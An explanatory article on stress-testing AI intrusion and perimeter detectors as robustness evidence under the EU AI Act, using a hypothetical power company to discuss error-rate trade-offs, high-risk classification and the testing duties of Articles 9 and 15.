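# Stress-testing AI security detectors as robustness evidence under the EU AI Act

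## Security detectors, stress tests and the AI Act in brief

A security detector is an AI system that monitors activity, such as network traffic, files, camera images or radar returns, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack or intrusion. Organisations use detectors because staff cannot watch every connection or every metre of fence all day. Under the European Union's AI Act, some of these detectors count as high-risk, and their makers will have to show that they keep working under adverse conditions. A stress-testing suite can provide that evidence. It is a versioned set of test cases, data, attack procedures, metrics and pass marks for testing a detector under adverse conditions defined in advance.

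Most detectors take an input, such as a network connection, a file or a few seconds of video, and compute a score that rises with the evidence of an attack. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise it does nothing, and usually nobody looks at the event again. An alarm either goes to a person, who checks it and decides what to do, or triggers an automatic response such as blocking the connection.

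### Two detectors at one power company

A hypothetical electricity company runs a substation and a computer network. Its government has designated it a critical entity, an operator of services the country cannot easily do without. The company uses two detectors.

The perimeter detector protects the substation with thermal and daylight cameras along the fence and a ground radar that tracks anything moving within a few hundred metres of it. Software combines their data and scores how likely each moving object is to be a person or vehicle on the way in. An attack means anyone crossing the fence without permission, whether to steal copper, sabotage a transformer or complete a dare. Foxes, plastic sheeting in the wind and the company's own technicians count as harmless events. An alarm switches on the floodlights and sends a short clip to a guard in a distant control room, who dismisses it or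 sends a patrol. Delay matters as well as detection, because an alarm that comes when the intruder is already beside the transformer is of little use if the patrol needs twenty minutes to arrive. If the detector misses an intruder, the intruder can die, or a transformer can be lost and the homes it supplies left without power. The European Commission gives similar reasons for regulating safety components in critical infrastructure, saying their failure could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity.

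The network detector receives copies of the company's network traffic, which show which machine contacted which, when, how much data moved, and any unencrypted contents. An attack might be malware contacting its operator's server, or an intruder with a stolen password moving from machine to machine. Harmless activity such as nightly backups and software updates can look similar. Alarms go to security analysts, who may cut a machine off from the network, though software does this automatically in the clearest cases. A missed attack gives the intruder time, perhaps weeks, to steal data, encrypt servers for ransom or look for a route to the systems that control the grid. The detector has no link to those control systems.

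The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify camera and radar protection of electricity sites as high-risk, but not cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks. The high-risk duties will therefore normally apply only to the perimeter detector, although the testing problems are much the same for both types of detector.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

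A detector can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do raise one. In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, a paper on metrics for network detectors, these rates are conditional probabilities. For a threshold *t*:

- miss rate(*t*) = P(score < *t* | attack) = 1 − detection rate(*t*)
- false-alarm rate(*t*) = P(score ≥ *t* | no attack)

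Raising the threshold *t* can stop some events from triggering an alarm but cannot make new ones trigger it, so the miss rate rises or stays the same, and the false-alarm rate falls or stays the same. Lowering *t* does the reverse. Moving the threshold cannot improve both rates at once, so improving both requires a better detector or better sensors.

To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose the network detector scores a million connections a day, and 20 of them belong to attacks.

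| Threshold | Miss rate | Attacks missed per day | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1 | 0.2% | about 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 3 | 0.02% | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 8 | 0.002% | about 20 |

If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, the false alarms at the 0.5 threshold take about 167 hours a day, a full shift for 21 people. At 0.9, one analyst can clear the queue in a morning, but eight attacks go undetected. Attacks are so rare that even with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, more than nine in ten alarms are false.

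A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a detector that raises an alarm at everything misses nothing. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, warns that testers must keep the same configuration when they measure false alarms and detections. Otherwise a vendor could quote the miss rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a relaxed one. Both rates also depend on the network. NIST noted that "there is no such thing as a standard network," and the same detector may produce different false-alarm rates on different networks.

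Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the available trade-offs between the two. The curve is useful for choosing a threshold if used with some caution. NIST pointed out that many detectors of the time gave only a low, medium or high priority, which produces a few coarse points rather than a curve. Human operators also use network maps, trouble reports from users and their memory of which alarms are usually false, rather than working through alarms in order of score.

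Harmless events on camera have no natural count, since a swaying branch could be one event or five hundred. For the perimeter detector, testers therefore count false alarms per hour of operation rather than per harmless event.

### How a stress test differs from a held-out sample

Developers normally test a detector that learns from data by setting aside part of the data they collect, training the detector on the rest and measuring its error rates on the held-out part. This exposes a detector that has merely memorised its training data. But the held-out data usually comes from the same months, the same sites and mostly the same attacks as the training data, so the test only estimates how the detector will perform under similar conditions. This is a particularly narrow basis for judging how well it detects attacks. NIST observed that a detector's measured success depends largely on which attacks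 the testers use.

A stress test measures how a detector performs under a chosen condition, such as fog, a dead camera, lost packets, a malware family absent from the training data, or an attacker who knows how the detector works. If the condition varies in severity, the tester increases it in steps, keeping the threshold and everything else fixed, and measures both error rates at each step. This shows how fast performance falls and at what point the detector stops being useful. Some detectors degrade gradually, while others work almost normally up to a certain severity and then fail abruptly, so operators need to know which kind they have bought.

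NIST's bulletin gives an early example from the products of 2003. As traffic grew, most network detectors began to drop packets and so missed some attacks. Past a certain volume, most detected none. Those products are obsolete, but the example still matters because a held-out sample from a quiet network would not reveal the problem. An attacker can also cause the overload on purpose by sending more harmless traffic than the detector can handle, or by sending packets crafted to set off more false alarms than the human operator can keep up with. In the AI Act's terms, accidental overload concerns robustness and deliberate overload concerns cybersecurity, though a test bench may produce both with the same traffic generator.

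Averages hide failures of this sort. Suppose the perimeter detector misses 2% of intruders in clear weather and 60% in dense fog, and fog accounts for 3% of the intrusions in the held-out sample. The overall miss rate is then 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 60%, or about 3.7%. For many AI systems, bad conditions occur at their natural frequency, so an average over that frequency is a fair summary. An intruder, however, can wait for fog and face a detector that misses 60% of the time. This is the strongest reason to report a security detector's results separately for each condition.

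False alarms need the same treatment. If a storm produces forty alarms an hour and the guard mutes the system, the miss rate is in effect 100% for the rest of the night, regardless of the detector's scores.

Stress test results alone do not give an expected miss rate over a year of service, because the tester picks the conditions. To estimate that rate, the operator must also know how often each condition occurs at the site, and still needs ordinary samples or field trials to find out.

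### Roles and checks under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, places extensive duties on high-risk systems and places light duties or none on most other systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Those laws cover products such as lifts and medical devices. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The perimeter detector is high-risk under Annex III.

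Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. If the power company buys its perimeter detector, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company's own engineers build one and put it into service under the company's name, the company is both. The split matters for testing because the provider is responsible for the evidence of robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15, while the deployer owns the site, which has its own fog, wildlife and fencing.

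Before a high-risk system goes on the market, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an outside organisation called a notified body takes part. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and lists the kinds of system for which notified bodies can seek designation. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones. The provider of an ordinary perimeter detector therefore carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine its test results before the first sale. As a result, the assessment relies heavily on the quality of the provider's own test suite.

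Harmonised standards would make that job easier. Once the Official Journal cites one of these European standards, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities initially assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. For now, providers have to design robustness tests without a harmonised standard to follow.

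After a system goes on sale, market surveillance authorities take over. These public bodies, mostly national, can investigate a system and order its provider to correct it. If one corporate group makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead, with some exceptions. This could apply to a network detector that a large AI company builds on its own language model.

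### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The entry below for the EU's own large-scale IT systems follows the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

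| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, such as the perimeter detector |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for systems embedded in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems in Annex X |

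The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same 2027 and 2028 dates, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Latvia's central bank.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the application date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A recital, which is non-binding but guides interpretation, ties this rule to the system's type and model. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before that date, it may keep selling the same model without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A perimeter detector whose first unit entered service in mid-2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without the evidence that the Act requires for a new system.

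Systems intended for public authorities do not get this indefinite exemption. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. That deadline probably does not apply to a privately owned grid company, but a municipal utility should check whether it counts as a public authority.

The grace period may help providers of security detectors less than it seems. Attackers change their methods, and a detector whose design has not changed since 2027 will probably become less effective. Providers respond by retraining the model on new data, and sometimes by replacing it. A new model or radar looks like a significant change, which would trigger the full set of duties, including conformity assessment. Retraining the same model on new data is harder to classify, and neither Article 111(2) nor the recital contains a rule for it.

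## Deciding whether a detector is a high-risk system

These dates matter only to providers whose systems are high-risk. Providers decide this themselves before the first sale, and a market surveillance authority can later overturn their decision. The most detailed help is in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026. The Commission's page still lists them as a draft, so anyone relying on them should first check for an adopted version.

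Even if adopted, the draft guidelines would not settle every case. The European Commission states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendments by seven weeks and quotes the old definition of a safety component.

### Intended purpose

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Human involvement does not change the classification. A perimeter detector stays high-risk even if a guard confirms every alarm, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

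The product must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A network detector that only compares traffic with a fixed list of attack signatures may fall outside this definition, in which case the high-risk rules would not apply to it. If the vendor adds a trained anomaly model, the detector may meet the definition.

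If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it, for example by showing the detector shutting down a turbine.

### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The perimeter detector falls under this point. On the Commission's reading, a system must be a safety component, belong to one of those sectors, and be intended for use by a designated critical entity.

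Article 3(14), as amended in 2026, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The draft guidelines already used almost the same words, so the new definition alone should not change many of their conclusions.

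For critical infrastructure, however, the European Commission applies a stricter test than the definition. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure through one of six functions, which include detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, preventing or limiting that harm, and supervising another safety system. This test gives little weight to the half of the definition that concerns the consequences of failure, which the amended Act makes more prominent. The new Article 6(1b) provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". If a system warns of danger without directly averting it, the provider could therefore find it exempt under the Commission's test and still lose in court.

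The Commission also excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, relying on Recital 55 of the Act. Its examples include a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, and a tool that helps detect unauthorised access. The network detector fits this description, but its exemption rests on a recital and draft guidelines, neither of which is binding. When legislators rewrote the safety-component rules in 2026, they listed several uses that do not count, such as convenience and performance optimisation, but left out cybersecurity. Still, they stated their intent clearly in the 2024 recital, and a court would need a good reason to disregard it.

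The list of sectors is narrower than the everyday meaning of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports are not on it, and the European Commission notes that "electricity" excludes hydrogen and "gas" excludes oil. Point 2 also excludes nuclear energy production, although it could cover safety components in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. The same perimeter detector might therefore be high-risk when it guards the plant's switchyard but not the reactor building.

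The designation requirement comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which member states identify the operators of essential services. The AI Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets and systems necessary for an essential service. The Commission infers that the operator must also have been designated, but the definition does not mention designation, so a court could decide that it also covers operators that have not been designated. An operator may also keep its designation secret, which makes it hard for a vendor to tell whether the requirements apply. The Commission says that vendors can build to the high-risk requirements regardless, and that operators can demand compliance in a contract without saying why.

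### The electricity examples

The draft includes worked examples for each sector. Those below are for electricity, except the patrol robot, which comes from the heating sector.

| Example | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control for perimeter protection | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
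| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Serves only cybersecurity and runs independently of the systems that control the grid |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decisions |
| Warning the control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and not essential for safe operation |
| Robot that patrols a heating plant | No | Only detects problems and cannot intervene |

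These answers are hard to reconcile. The two systems that look for anomalies in grid data have nearly identical descriptions, and both leave the decision to a person, yet only one is classified as high-risk. One possible distinction is that the high-risk system informs immediate decisions, such as a shutdown, while the other may serve future improvements to the grid. But the European Commission bases the exemption partly on an operator checking the anomalies, even though it says elsewhere in the same document that human involvement has no effect on classification.

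The patrol robot example makes the perimeter detector harder to classify. The Commission exempts the robot because it can only detect, even though the Commission's own list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations. A perimeter detector also mainly detects, and relies on a guard to send the patrol. The hypothetical company's detector also switches on floodlights, which might count as intervening. A cheaper model that only sends a video clip would be harder to distinguish from the robot.

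Paragraph 185 of the draft is even harder to reconcile with the table, because it excludes components designed solely to prevent "any damages caused by third parties". Copper thieves and saboteurs are third parties, so a literal reading would exclude the Commission's own perimeter example. The paragraph also mentions intermediation services, which suggests that its drafters may have been thinking of online platforms rather than physical perimeters. It could be argued that a detector that also protects trespassers from electrocution does not exist solely to prevent damage by others. That would support high-risk status, so a vendor hoping to avoid the duties would argue instead that preventing such damage is its detector's only purpose.

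Whether a backup system exists does not clearly determine the classification either. The European Commission says classification should take account of any redundant system that could prevent the harm, and it exempts the outage warnings partly for this reason. But it classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it calls the system an additional safety component that is not needed to manage the bridge.

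It is sensible to treat the perimeter detector as high-risk, because the draft guidelines explicitly name this type of system as an example. A provider arguing otherwise would have to rely on paragraph 185, which is a general sentence, or on an analogy with the patrol robot. The final guidelines may resolve the conflict, but a provider that waits for them will have less time to collect test data, including fog data from a full winter.

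The position of network detectors depends more on their design. Some recent research papers place malware detectors and industrial intrusion detectors clearly within Annex III. For an ordinary malware detector, that is hard to reconcile with Recital 55, even if the customer is a power company. The classification is easier to defend for detectors in industrial control systems. Suppose a detector reads the commands sent to circuit breakers and blocks any that would damage a transformer. It does not serve cybersecurity alone, because it also stops dangerous commands sent by mistake and protects equipment directly. A detector that watches the same control network for known malware and only alerts an analyst probably remains exempt. Both products could be called "industrial intrusion detectors", so the label does not show whether a detector is exempt.

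### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can exempt a system with an Annex III use if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, and a working detector is unlikely to meet any of them.

The exemption for narrow procedural tasks suits software that sorts documents or finds duplicates. The Commission says it will not usually cover a system that scores or ranks its inputs, as most detectors do. Another exemption covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, but a detector acts before anyone has looked at the event. The exemption for preparatory tasks allows a system to supply general background information but not to evaluate the case at hand, which a detector does when it raises an alarm about a particular person at a fence.

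The remaining condition covers systems that detect patterns in human decisions, or deviations from those patterns. The Act's example is a system that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies after the teacher has finished. Detectors of unusual network traffic or unusual movement near a fence do not meet this condition. The Commission also rules out the whole exemption for a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, because the system helps prevent direct damage to the building and harm to people. A perimeter detector has a similar role.

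The Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a vendor cannot sell the tracking software, the scoring model and the alarm screen separately and claim an exemption for each. A tool that removes exact duplicates from the alarm queue might qualify for an exemption on its own, but not as part of such a system.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can penalize the provider.

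### Detectors inside regulated products

A detector outside Annex III can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers regulated products that need a third-party assessment and the safety components of those products. The European Commission treats the third-party assessment requirement as met even if the law for a product lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess it themselves.

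The Commission says in paragraph 38 of the draft that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. It explains in a footnote that Recital 55 excludes such components only in critical infrastructure. Failure includes false negatives, false positives, drift and delays, so an attack that a detector misses can count. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and purely financial loss is not enough.

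A hospital infusion pump might have a built-in detector that blocks forged dosing commands. If the detector missed one, the patient could receive a fatal dose. Where medical device law requires an outside assessment of the pump, the detector would probably be high-risk. The same software on the hospital's billing network would not be, because a failure there would cause only financial loss. Oddly, the pump's detector would then face stricter rules under the AI Act than a detector monitoring a national electricity grid's communications network.

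The European Union changed this route in several ways in 2026. Under Article 6(1a), systems used solely for convenience, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety are now not safety components. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the rules still cover the infusion pump's detector.

Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status if a product needs it only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals. This matters to the perimeter detector's vendor because the detector's ground radar is radio equipment, one of the product groups in Annex I. The company's detector remains high-risk under Annex III. But if the vendor sells the same radar to a furniture warehouse, a radio-spectrum assessment will not make it high-risk there.

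The amendments also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly. The draft's example of a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area is therefore out of date in one respect, because the system's robustness requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028.

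### Biometrics, policing and borders

In the biometrics section of Annex III, point 1(a) covers only remote biometric identification systems. These establish who someone is, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission says that searching for weapons, clothing or number plates does not use biometric data, and neither does a system that only recognises suspicious objects at a station. The perimeter detector distinguishes people from foxes but does not identify anyone, so it also falls outside point 1(a).

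The company's own technicians cause false alarms, which the vendor might reduce by matching faces or gaits at the fence against a staff database. The detector would then probably become a remote biometric identification system, because it would compare people with stored biometric data without their active involvement. Recognising a logo on the technicians' jackets would avoid this problem, since the Commission does not treat logos as biometric identifiers, but an intruder could steal a jacket. A face scanner at the gate closely matches an example, set at a power plant, that the Commission places outside point 1(a).

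Vendors should also be careful about claiming to detect hostile intent, because point 1(c) covers emotion recognition and the Commission's discussion treats intentions in the same way as emotions. Inferring emotions from posture, movement or facial expressions uses biometric data. A perimeter detector that tracks a person's route towards the fence makes no such inference, but one that scores how aggressive the person's walk looks may.

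Point 6 covers law-enforcement uses by the police and by private parties acting on their behalf. The European Commission says a private party acts on behalf of the police if the police delegate an activity to it or ask for its support in specific cases. A power company guarding its own substation acts on its own behalf. The five uses in point 6 include assessing an individual's risk of offending and profiling people during an investigation, but not detecting guns, even when the police are the customer.

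Border control is different because point 7(d) covers detecting people as well as recognising and identifying them. If a border authority installed the substation's cameras and radar on a border fence, they could be high-risk without using any biometric data. Much of the test suite would still apply, but the legal basis would be different.

Some network detectors look for employees who may be stealing data. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers certain systems for managing work relationships, including those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a detector that gives each employee a risk score may fall within it. Such scoring is likely to be profiling, in which case the provider could not use the Article 6(3) exemption.

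### Reasons to test a detector that is not high-risk

The network detector's vendor may have no duty under Article 15 to test the detector's robustness, but customers can still require such testing. The European Commission notes that a critical entity may require compliance with the AI Act in its procurement documents, and that other operators may choose, for security or liability reasons, systems that meet the high-risk requirements. A vendor that already has a stress-testing suite can respond to such a tender without having to build the suite before the deadline.

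Whether or not it is high-risk, a commercial network detector will normally also have to meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of "products with digital elements" (hardware and software). The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers. For high-risk systems, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Parts of a test suite can serve both laws, particularly tests of whether an attacker can disable or tamper with the detector.

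A detector's classification may also change. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. More often, the classification will change because a customer uses the product in a new way. For example, the power company might connect its network detector to the grid controls, so that an alarm can open a circuit breaker. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then need robustness evidence for a detector it did not build.

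Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must in that situation provide relevant technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A power company that may later want to connect its detector to the grid should check for that clause before buying.

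## What the Act requires the tests to show

Article 15 of the Act lists the properties a high-risk detector must have, and Article 9 requires the provider to test for them. Neither article sets numerical limits, such as the share of intruders a perimeter detector may miss in fog. The provider has to choose and defend those limits, although the wording of the two articles narrows the choice.

### Article 15 paragraph by paragraph

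Paragraph 1, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act does not define consistency. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent, because machine-learning researchers often measure stability that way.

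Variance alone would be a poor guide for a detector. For example, one perimeter detector might miss 2% of intruders in eleven months of the year and 14% in a foggy December, while a rival product misses 10% every month. The rival's miss rate never varies, but with equal numbers of intrusions each month, it misses more than three times as many people over the year. A limit on the miss rate in the worst month would be more useful.

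It is also unclear whether "lifecycle" covers only the years in operation or everything from design to decommissioning. Article 2(8) exempts most testing and development before sale, so Nolte and colleagues suggest that the word may mean providers should consider these requirements while designing the system, as well as when it is ready for use.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It adds no work for the provider, but it doesn't supply a ready-made test either. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the Act leaves open what counts as a suitable benchmark and who should maintain it. Existing benchmarks such as RobustBench, which compares models under adversarial attack, would reveal little about how a ground radar performs in heavy rain.

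Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider chooses the metrics, and a poor choice can hide serious failures. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all predictions that are correct. At its 0.7 threshold, the network detector misses 3 of the 20 daily attacks and raises about 200 false alarms in a million connections, so its accuracy is 99.98%. If an attacker gets all 20 attacks past it, its accuracy is still 99.98% after rounding. Software that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.998%. Any detector of rare events has this problem, so the declared metrics should include the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

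Article 13 also requires the provider to declare the levels of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. For example, if fog raises the miss rate to 60%, the provider should state that in the instructions.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The provider may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The perimeter detector has some redundancy because its cameras and radar cover the same ground. Suppose that in fog the cameras miss 40% of intruders, the radar misses 10%, and either can raise the alarm. The combined system misses 4% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the radar misses only people who crawl slowly and the cameras miss all of them too.

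Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then aggregate the results into a figure for the system. They acknowledge that components can depend on one another. For the cameras and radar, that dependence more than doubles the miss rate, and only a test of the complete system in fog would reveal it.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the perimeter detector retrains each month on clips that guards have reviewed, and guards see only the clips that raised an alarm. An intruder the detector missed is then never labelled as an intruder in the new training data, and may be included as ordinary background, which trains the detector to ignore similar people. Paragraph 4 does not mention models that stay fixed after sale, but Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 may still require action on these,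 because their outputs can change their surroundings. For example, thieves who learn which stretch of fence never triggers the floodlights will start to use it.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address several attacks specific to AI:

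- **Data poisoning:** someone tampers with the training data, for example by labelling clips of crawling people as foxes.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a pre-trained component, such as an object recogniser that the vendor downloaded.
- **Evasion:** someone alters the input, perhaps by wearing a patterned coat that the camera software does not recognise as a person.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts information about the model or its training data, which could help an intruder to rehearse an evasion.

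The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues would limit it to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They propose identifying these vulnerabilities by imagining the AI model replaced with a rule-based program and asking whether the weakness would disappear. The patterned coat would not fool a simple rule that reacts to body heat, so that weakness is AI-specific. A blanket that hides body heat would defeat both the rule and the AI model, so that weakness is not. The answer depends on which replacement one imagines, but the provider has to deal with the blanket anyway, because the opening sentence of paragraph 5 covers all system vulnerabilities.

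Another omission may matter more: paragraph 5 mentions only technical measures, whereas paragraph 4 calls for both technical and organisational ones. Vetting the people who label training clips is an organisational measure, and probably a better defence against false labels than most software. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether the provider has an implied duty to take such measures. Deployers must take both kinds to ensure they use the system according to its instructions.

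### The testing duties in Article 9

Article 9 requires a risk management system, and its paragraphs 6 to 8 contain the testing duties. Under Article 9(6), tests must help the provider identify the most appropriate risk management measures. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's requirements. A test suite containing only conditions the detector is known to pass might support the claim of compliance, but it would not help the provider identify missing measures.

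Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, subject to the safeguards in Article 60. For the perimeter detector, that could mean staged intrusions at a working substation. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test during development as appropriate, and in any event before the system goes on the market or into service. It must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose.

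These thresholds are pass marks for the tests and are separate from the score at which a detector raises an alarm. The Act does not explain "probabilistic". A provider could read it as a limit on an error rate, such as missing at most 5% of intruders. A stricter reading would also require a stated level of confidence that the true rate is below the limit. The two readings differ greatly in small tests. A detector that misses one of 20 staged intruders has an observed miss rate of 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be above 20%.

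The requirement to define thresholds beforehand stops a vendor from measuring a miss rate of 7% and then announcing a limit of 8%. The requirement is hard to enforce when the vendor assesses its own product. An honest vendor can protect itself by making a dated record of its thresholds before the first test run.

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues distinguish paragraph 4 (robustness) from paragraph 5 (cybersecurity) by whether a failure is accidental or deliberately caused. On this reading, legal robustness roughly matches what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which is stable performance despite noise or distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use). Legal cybersecurity includes adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, as well as more conventional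 concerns such as data theft and denial of service.

They offer this mapping as a rule of thumb, and the Act doesn't follow it throughout. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission moved resistance to attack to cybersecurity when it drafted the Act, but Recital 27 still uses the older meaning of robustness. Guidance documents may therefore use "robustness" to cover deliberate attacks too, and a provider should check which meaning applies before sorting test results by that word.

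The EU Cybersecurity Act, a separate law on certification, creates another mismatch because it defines cybersecurity to cover accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can create a presumption of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The same certificate might include tests of accidental failure that the AI Act treats as robustness.

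Intent is an awkward criterion for a security detector, because real intruders nearly always act deliberately. A thief who climbs the fence on a clear night is attacking the substation, not the detector, so a miss is a matter of accuracy. A thief who wears a blanket to hide body heat is trying to change the detector's output, so paragraph 5 applies. A thief who waits for fog fits neither paragraph neatly, because fog is an environmental condition but the thief has chosen it to exploit a weakness. The test would be the same under either paragraph, so it is practical to run it once and use the result for both.

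Which paragraph applies could still affect how good the result has to be. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental failures, but only "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for robustness is slightly stricter, and suggest this is because providers have more control over accidental failures than over attackers. That reason is less convincing for an outdoor detector, because its vendor has no more control over the weather than over thieves, and customers buy the product to deal with hostile people. At a site that thieves often target, an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity may be as demanding as the robustness standard.

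A system can be "as resilient as possible" and still fail sometimes. Article 8(1) takes account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9(5) allows some residual risk. The state of the art gives a provider at least one outside reference point. If competing products miss fewer than 10% of intruders in dense fog, a provider whose detector misses 60% will struggle to argue that nothing better was possible. The state of the art also changes, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reconsider what level is appropriate.

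Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between performance on normal data and performance on altered data. By that measure, a detector that misses 50% of intruders in clear weather and 52% in fog is more robust than one that goes from 2% to 10%. The gap also depends on the metric, and Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a provider selects a metric that makes its system look better. Publishing both error rates for every condition, and not just the gap, makes this harder.

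The Act requires makers of the general-purpose AI models with the greatest potential impact to provide cybersecurity protection, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty for robustness. A provider that builds a detector on a general-purpose model may therefore receive no evidence from the model's maker about how the model handles noisy or unfamiliar inputs, and will have to produce its own.

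### Common thresholds or limits for each context

The Act deliberately omits numbers. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained that since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to essential requirements and left technical details to standards. How much detail the AI standards should contain is still an open question.

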